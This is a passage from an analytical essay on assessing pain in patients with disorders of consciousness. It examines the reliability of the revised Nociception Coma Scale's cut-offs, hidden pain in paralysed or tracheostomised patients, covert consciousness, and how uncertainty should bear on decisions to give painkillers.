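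A doctor on a ward usually knows the diagnosis already, so the difference between the vegetative and minimally conscious groups gives no further evidence that a patient feels pain. A grimace adds evidence only if vegetative patients who feel pain grimace more often than those who do not. If 10% of vegetative patients feel the squeeze, and these patients grimace or cry as often as minimally conscious patients do (58% of the time), the other 90% must do so about 18% of the time to produce the overall figure of 22%. A grimace would then raise the probability of pain from 10% to about 26%. If grimacing in vegetative patients is instead purely a reflex, equally common with and without pain, the probability would stay at 10%. The 2018 results fit both assumptions equally well.

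### Testing for consciousness without a report

The scale's developers have become more cautious since 2012. By 2018, Chatelle and colleagues thought researchers were far from being able to recommend a threshold for felt pain. In 2023, Bonin and colleagues still thought, mainly because of the brain scans, that the scores were related to cortical processing of pain.

Contrada and colleagues argue that no scale of this kind measures felt pain. They want clinicians to estimate how probable pain is by combining behaviour and bodily signs with measures of how well large networks in the patient's brain work together. Asking for a probability is sensible, but they do not explain how to calculate one, and the necessary figures are missing for the same reason as in the example of the grimace. Their proposal also assumes the cortical theory. A patient who cries but has poorly integrated brain activity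 would get a low estimate, which would be wrong if the brainstem is enough for felt pain.

The scale was reportedly revised because the original did not distinguish reflexes from responses that might involve the cortex. Removing the visual items did not solve that problem, because the motor, verbal and facial items, which contain all the doubtful cases, stayed the same.

In *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* (2010), Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne object to testing for consciousness only through reports and voluntary behaviour, because a patient who fails such tests may still be conscious. They propose treating consciousness as a natural kind, like gold. People could recognise gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew its atomic structure, and they were more confident when several tests agreed. Researchers would likewise look for a cluster of properties that occur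 together in people who are clearly conscious, then check how many of those properties a patient has.

On this approach, a high score would count for more if it regularly occurred with other signs that do not depend on movement. Cortese and colleagues describe one candidate from their earlier work. Some vegetative patients learned to associate a noxious stimulus with another stimulus, such as music, despite a gap between the two. Those patients became minimally conscious within four weeks, and some of them had shown no visible response to the noxious stimulus. Whether this sign belongs in the cluster is open to dispute, since Contrada and colleagues describe the learning as implicit, meaning that it need not involve awareness.

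Bayne and a larger group of researchers later concluded in *Tests for Consciousness in Humans and Beyond* (2024) that most existing tests are of limited use and that many of the groups most in need of a test have none. They also say that a test validated in conscious people may not work in people with very different brains, a difficulty the Nociception Coma Scale shares.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch argues that, while that difficulty remains, doctors should not assume that any patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness is incapable of experience, whether or not the patient meets the criteria for a minimally conscious state. He gives behaviour some weight as evidence of feeling, except in AI language models, which can reproduce human expressions of feeling because they learned from human writing. That explanation does not apply to the cries of a brain-injured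 patient.

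## What a low score can miss, and the decision to treat

Someone with a severe brain injury may feel pain without crying, grimacing or moving. Yet in the paper that introduced the cut-off of 5, Bonin and colleagues concluded that patients who score below 2 on the revised scale cannot perceive a stimulus as painful. Staff who accepted this could withhold painkillers from anyone who scores 0 or 1.

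### Does a score below 2 rule out pain?

The researchers had no data that could establish that a score of 0 or 1 rules out pain. They derived the cut-off of 5 from 13 patients whom they presumed to feel nothing, and only two of the 13 scored below 2. Such patients can show how high a score may go without pain, but to rule out pain at 0 or 1, researchers would have to study people who do feel pain and check that none of them scores that low.

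Minimally conscious patients come closest to such a group, since they are at least sometimes aware. After nail pressure, 17 of the 65 in the Liège records scored below 2. Some of them may have been unaware at that moment, or may have had no feeling in their hands. Motor problems may also have hidden some patients' responses, which Bonin and colleagues suggest as an explanation for the 23% sensitivity of the cut-off of 5. That explanation applies even more to scores of 0 and 1, because patients who can hardly move tend to score lowest.

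The number 2 probably comes from the 2018 study by Chatelle and colleagues, where it was the cutoff that best separated responses to a noxious stimulus from responses to a touch. Six of the 28 vegetative patients and two of the 57 minimally conscious ones scored below 2 right after a noxious stimulus. Chatelle and colleagues warned that a preserved capacity for pain could go undetected. In their 2023 review, Bonin and colleagues also wrote that patients who show no clinical signs of pain may still consciously experience it. The evidence supports this later position much better than the claim about scores below 2.

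### Paralysis, stiff muscles and lost feeling

Each subscale depends on a part of the body that the injury or its treatment may have disabled. The table gives the highest score a patient can reach on the revised scale, however much pain they feel.

| The patient cannot | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Make a sound | 6 |
| Move the arms | 6 |
| Make a sound or move the arms | 3 |
| Make a sound, or move the arms or face | 0 |

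These figures assume that the examiner recognises a silent cry. If not, the first figure falls to 5 and the third to 2. A patient who can move only the face therefore cannot reach a cut-off of 4 or 5. This situation is common. Bonin and colleagues describe the facial subscale as the only one clinicians can rely on when a patient has severe spastic paresis, has a breathing tube or cannot articulate speech.

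Most of these patients have spasticity, and a spastic arm may already be bent tightly against the chest, with little room to withdraw. A flaccid arm does not move at all. The studies behind the cut-offs of 4 and 5 excluded patients with flaccid arms, so nobody knows how well the cut-offs work for them, but they can only miss more cases than in the patients studied.

Loss of feeling also lowers the score. If a patient has no feeling in either hand, a score of 0 after nail pressure is correct for the fingers but doesn't show whether the patient has pain elsewhere. Riganello, Soddu and Tonin (2021), in *Addressing Pain for a Proper Rehabilitation Process in Patients*, write that reduced, absent and heightened sensation are all frequent after brain injury and can change how patients respond. When the score after nail pressure is low but staff still suspect pain, Contrada and colleagues suggest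 using a personalised stimulus instead.

### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome can feel pain while showing almost none of the usual behaviour. Their limbs and face are largely paralysed and they cannot speak, so they might score 0 after nail pressure, or 2 if a spinal reflex pulled the hand away. They could still tell the examiner that it hurt, and even rate the pain from 0 to 10, by blinking or moving their eyes.

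Many of these patients do not report their pain, even though they could. In the 2022 survey that Bonin and colleagues cite, only 28% of those with pain used a communication code to tell staff about it. Some cried or winced instead, which staff could mistake for a reflex. Bonin and colleagues therefore advise staff to ask these patients about pain regularly.

The Nociception Coma Scale is not meant for people with locked-in syndrome, but their scores are still relevant because doctors who mistake the syndrome for a vegetative state would be likely to use the scale. A minimally conscious patient can have damage to the same motor pathways in addition to other injuries. Such a patient would be just as unable to show pain, and could not explain by blinking that the score was wrong.

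### Patients with a tube in the airway

A tracheostomy tube enters the windpipe through the front of the neck. Many types let the breath bypass the vocal cords, which leaves the patient silent. This could explain why Lejeune and colleagues found lower total scores in patients with a tracheostomy.

The evidence that patients with a tracheostomy have lower totals is fairly weak. The p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. More of the patients with a tracheostomy were also vegetative (about 17 of 28, compared with eight of the 37 without one). Lejeune and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to the tube because motor and facial subscores were similar in the two groups. That is plausible, but vegetative patients cannot score for intelligible speech with or without a tube, so diagnosis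 may explain part of the difference.

A cut-off of 2 was still the best choice for the patients with a tracheostomy, but only 20 of the 28 (71%) reached it after nail pressure, compared with 89 of the other 97 patients (92%) in the study's larger sample. The 2023 review by Bonin and colleagues reports that a tracheostomy did not affect this cut-off's sensitivity, which does not match these figures. Lejeune and colleagues recommend recording alongside the score whether the patient has a tube that prevents speech. This is a sensible minimum, since a later reader would otherwise mistake silence for a lack of response.

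For patients on a ventilator, a better solution is the version of the scale that replaces the verbal items with ventilator items. In the Spanish study by López-López and colleagues, each patient underwent two noxious procedures, windpipe suctioning and nail pressure, and one harmless one, in which an examiner rubbed the forearm with gauze. The median score was 5 during suctioning, 3 during nail pressure and 0 during rubbing. The area under the ROC curve was 0.952, so a randomly picked score from a noxious procedure would exceed a randomly picked score from the harmless one about 95% of the time.

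That is an excellent result for detecting a noxious procedure. However, as in the earlier cut-off studies, the researchers assumed that the procedure was painful, and they acknowledge having no gold standard for pain. The assumption is particularly uncertain here because every patient was receiving painkillers, sedatives or both, which may have prevented some of the pain. Suctioning can also make a patient cough against the ventilator by reflex, and the ventilator items contributed less during nail pressure.

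The study also left out many of the patients most likely to score too low. López-López and colleagues excluded people who had severe polyneuropathy (widespread nerve damage), were deeply sedated or had been given muscle relaxants, because these limit or suppress behaviour. The results therefore support using the new version in patients who cannot speak because of a breathing tube but can still move, though they do not show that it works in patients who can neither speak nor move.

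### Awareness that only brain recordings reveal

Injuries that prevent movement can also hide awareness. To look for this covert consciousness, researchers ask a patient to perform a mental task, such as imagining a game of tennis, while fMRI or scalp electrodes (EEG) record brain activity. If the activity repeatedly follows the instructions, the patient has probably heard and understood them.

The largest such study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), assessed 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI, EEG or both. Earlier studies had mostly found 10% to 20%. Contrada and colleagues (2026) still give a figure of about a quarter.

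The 241 patients included people in the "minus" form of the minimally conscious state, who already show some awareness. The published percentages imply that about 28 (20%) of the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state responded. In *Can she hear me?*, palliative care specialist Hawkins (2026) applies the figure of up to one in four to vegetative patients, which is slightly too high on these data.

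The true rate is uncertain. The measured rate ranged from 2% to 45% across the six centres, which recruited different patients and used different tests. The tests also miss many people who are aware. Of 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) did so on fMRI or EEG. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tasks demand more memory and sustained attention than a bedside command. Hawkins describes a woman who failed such a test but later recovered and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

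These missed cases suggest that 25% is too low. But agreement between fMRI and EEG was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02 to 0.04. The two methods could disagree this often if each misses most aware patients, but some of the positive results may also be false. The sample may not be typical either, because the patients with long-standing injuries had all survived and reached a specialist centre. Even so, covert consciousness is common enough that doctors should not treat a vegetative diagnosis as proof that a patient is unaware.

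Following a command in a scanner is good evidence of awareness because it is hard to see how someone could understand an instruction, remember it and act on it for minutes while unconscious. It isn't direct evidence about pain, because nobody has applied a noxious stimulus. An aware patient may still have lost feeling in the hand or have a rare condition such as pain asymbolia. But most people who are aware dislike having a fingernail squeezed, so a positive result makes it much more likely that the patient can feel pain. Some patients can also answer yes-or-no questions by imagining one thing for yes and another for no. Staff could ask them whether something hurts and so get the report of pain that is otherwise missing.

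Failing a test that asks a patient to imagine playing tennis is weak evidence that the patient feels no pain, because the task requires language and sustained attention, and feeling a broken leg requires neither.

Covert consciousness also affects how strongly a low score suggests that a patient feels no pain. Suppose 20% of vegetative patients are covertly conscious and would feel a squeezed fingernail, and 21% of all vegetative patients score below 2, as in the 2018 study. If the covertly conscious patients scored below 2 as rarely as minimally conscious patients did in that study (2 of 57), a score below 2 would reduce the probability that a patient feels the squeeze from 20% to about 3%. But covertly conscious patients may move much less than minimally conscious ones. If they score below 2 as often as other vegetative patients, a low score leaves the probability at 20%.

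### The harm of leaving pain untreated, and of sedation

A noxious stimulus can harm a patient in ways besides causing felt pain. According to López-López and colleagues, the consequences of untreated pain in intensive care include raised pressure inside the skull and a higher metabolic rate in the brain. Contrada and colleagues add that it can worsen spasticity and trigger bouts of overactivity in the sympathetic nervous system. Some of these effects could occur in a patient who feels nothing, because nociception alone can drive reflexes and autonomic responses.

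Pain can make a patient seem less conscious too. People with chronic pain often sleep badly, and Bonin and colleagues argue that poor sleep may leave a brain-injured patient too tired to show signs of awareness during an examination. They report that most patients in the Liège painkiller trial showed signs of pain when a physiotherapist stretched their limbs, but only 33% were receiving pain treatment when they joined.

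Drugs can have the same effect. High doses of opioids reduce the release of the chemical messenger acetylcholine in the thalamus, which can make a patient less alert. According to Riganello and colleagues, opioids can also cloud thinking and slow breathing, and drugs that enhance the messenger GABA, which doctors may give for nerve pain or agitation, can cause drowsiness and fatigue.

Sedation is easy to mistake for pain relief on this scale. A drowsy patient grimaces and moves less, so the score falls. The same patient may stop localising a noxious stimulus or following a mirror with their eyes, and an examiner could then wrongly diagnose a vegetative state. Staff who give a sedating drug therefore need to monitor consciousness as well as the pain score. Bonin and colleagues recommend using the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised for this and adjusting the dose step by step.

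The opposite risk is that staff withhold painkillers to keep a patient alert for testing. Some evidence suggests that painkillers can relieve pain without reducing alertness. In the unblinded 2016 study, scores on the pain scale fell without a significant loss of consciousness, and Bonin and colleagues cite another study in which patients with severe spasticity became more conscious after a painkiller. These results are a reason not to withhold all pain relief for fear of sedation, though they don't justify promising that painkillers will improve alertness.

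### What staff believe and what guidelines recommend

In the European survey, 96% of doctors thought that minimally conscious patients can feel pain, but only 56% thought vegetative patients can. If beliefs like these guide prescriptions, two vegetative patients with the same fracture could receive different treatment depending on their doctor. Uncertain diagnosis makes this worse, since a minimally conscious patient misdiagnosed as vegetative may lose pain relief.

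The 2018 guideline of the American Academy of Neurology recommends the revised scale for assessing pain in these patients and, according to Bonin and colleagues, recommends no other behavioural scale. Recommending the scale does not determine which score calls for a painkiller, and in 2023 the review still found no clear guidelines or clinical consensus on assessment. The review advises assessing and treating pain more systematically and regardless of the diagnosis.

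In a 2026 position paper, Contrada and colleagues go further, recommending that clinicians assume pain is possible whenever uncertainty persists and perform painful procedures only for a good clinical reason. They also warn against excessive sedation and advise looking for removable causes of distress, such as an awkward position or a blocked catheter, before giving a drug. Correcting these causes does not sedate the patient, so staff need very little evidence of pain to justify it.

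Hawkins goes further, arguing that doctors should strongly consider preventive or trial pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, including those with a negative scan, because the scans miss so many conscious patients. She draws on a principle that the philosopher Matthew Braddock calls "precautionary personhood". Under this principle, wrongly treating a conscious person as unconscious is morally worse than the opposite mistake, so when in doubt, doctors should presume that the patient is conscious.

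The principle is a good reason to take possible pain seriously, but it does not determine the dose. Someone who presumes a patient is conscious also has reason to protect that patient's alertness, which a heavy dose of morphine may take away. Hawkins accepts that doctors must weigh pain relief against alertness and rehabilitation, and review the balance over time. Giving every patient a painkiller, whether or not they have a condition likely to hurt, would also expose many people to side effects for no benefit.

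### Comparing patients with themselves

Instead of a fixed threshold, Chatelle and colleagues proposed in 2018 that staff score each patient regularly and look for three things:

1. The score rises over time, which may indicate a medical complication or a painful condition.
2. The score rises during care that might hurt, such as washing or moving the patient.
3. The score during such care is at least as high as the score after nail pressure.

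These rules avoid a large problem with cut-offs, which is that a patient with a tracheostomy and weak arms may never reach 4. A rise from 0 to 2 when a nurse turns the patient is still noticeable. The patient's limitations stay roughly the same from day to day, so a change in score is more informative than the total.

The rules have weaknesses. A patient who cannot move or make a sound will score 0 every time, so pain will not raise the score. A patient in constant pain may have a steady high score that looks like their normal state. In someone who is recovering consciousness, the score may rise because the patient can do more, as it did in some of the patients in Crotone. In a patient with numb hands, nail pressure may give a score of 0, and any score during care, even another 0, will then equal or exceed it. It therefore makes sense to apply the third rule only when the score has also risen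 above its level at rest.

Bonin and colleagues report that the nurses who thought cut-offs underestimate pain also wanted to supplement the scale with bodily measures. Heart rate or pupil size could help assess pain in a patient who cannot move, although neither is specific to pain.

Staff can also try a painkiller and score the patient before and after. Contrada and colleagues recommend matching the drug to the suspected cause. Paracetamol or an anti-inflammatory drug suits an injury, gabapentin-like drugs or antidepressants suit nerve pain, and baclofen or botulinum toxin suits spasticity. If a patient's score is always 0, staff cannot use it to tell whether a drug has worked, and have to rely on the known injury and on bodily signs.

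### Treating without knowing

A doctor can decide to treat without establishing that the patient feels pain. Let *p* be the probability that the patient feels pain, *B* the benefit of relieving it, and *C* the harm from the drug's side effects, including sedation. Relieving nociception may also have a benefit *N*, such as reduced spasticity, even if the patient feels no pain. On a simple weighing of benefits and harms, treatment is worthwhile if *pB* + *N* > *C*.

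Nobody can put exact values on these quantities, but rough ones show why a single threshold does not work. If *N* is zero, treatment is justified above a 10% probability of pain when the benefit of relief would be ten times the harm from the drug, and above 50% when it would be only twice the harm. An ordinary dose of paracetamol hardly sedates anyone, while a strong opioid can, so the same score may justify giving paracetamol but not the opioid.

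The score can affect the decision to treat without showing whether the patient feels pain. Suppose a vegetative patient usually scores 1 during washing but scores 4 one morning when a nurse moves the left leg. The rise is a reason to examine the leg. If an X-ray reveals a fracture, the doctor has good reason to stabilise it and give a painkiller, even if there is only a moderate chance that the patient feels pain.

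A second patient with the same fracture has flaccid arms, a tracheostomy and weak facial muscles, and scores 0 throughout. This patient would probably score 0 with or without pain, so the low score is almost no evidence either way. The fracture would hurt almost anyone who could feel it, so the case for treatment is about as strong as for the first patient.

The balance changes again when doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The patient no longer needs to be alert for rehabilitation or future examinations, which removes much of the reason to avoid sedation. A doctor may reasonably give a dying patient a sedating dose of painkiller even when the probability of pain is too low to justify that dose in someone who might recover.
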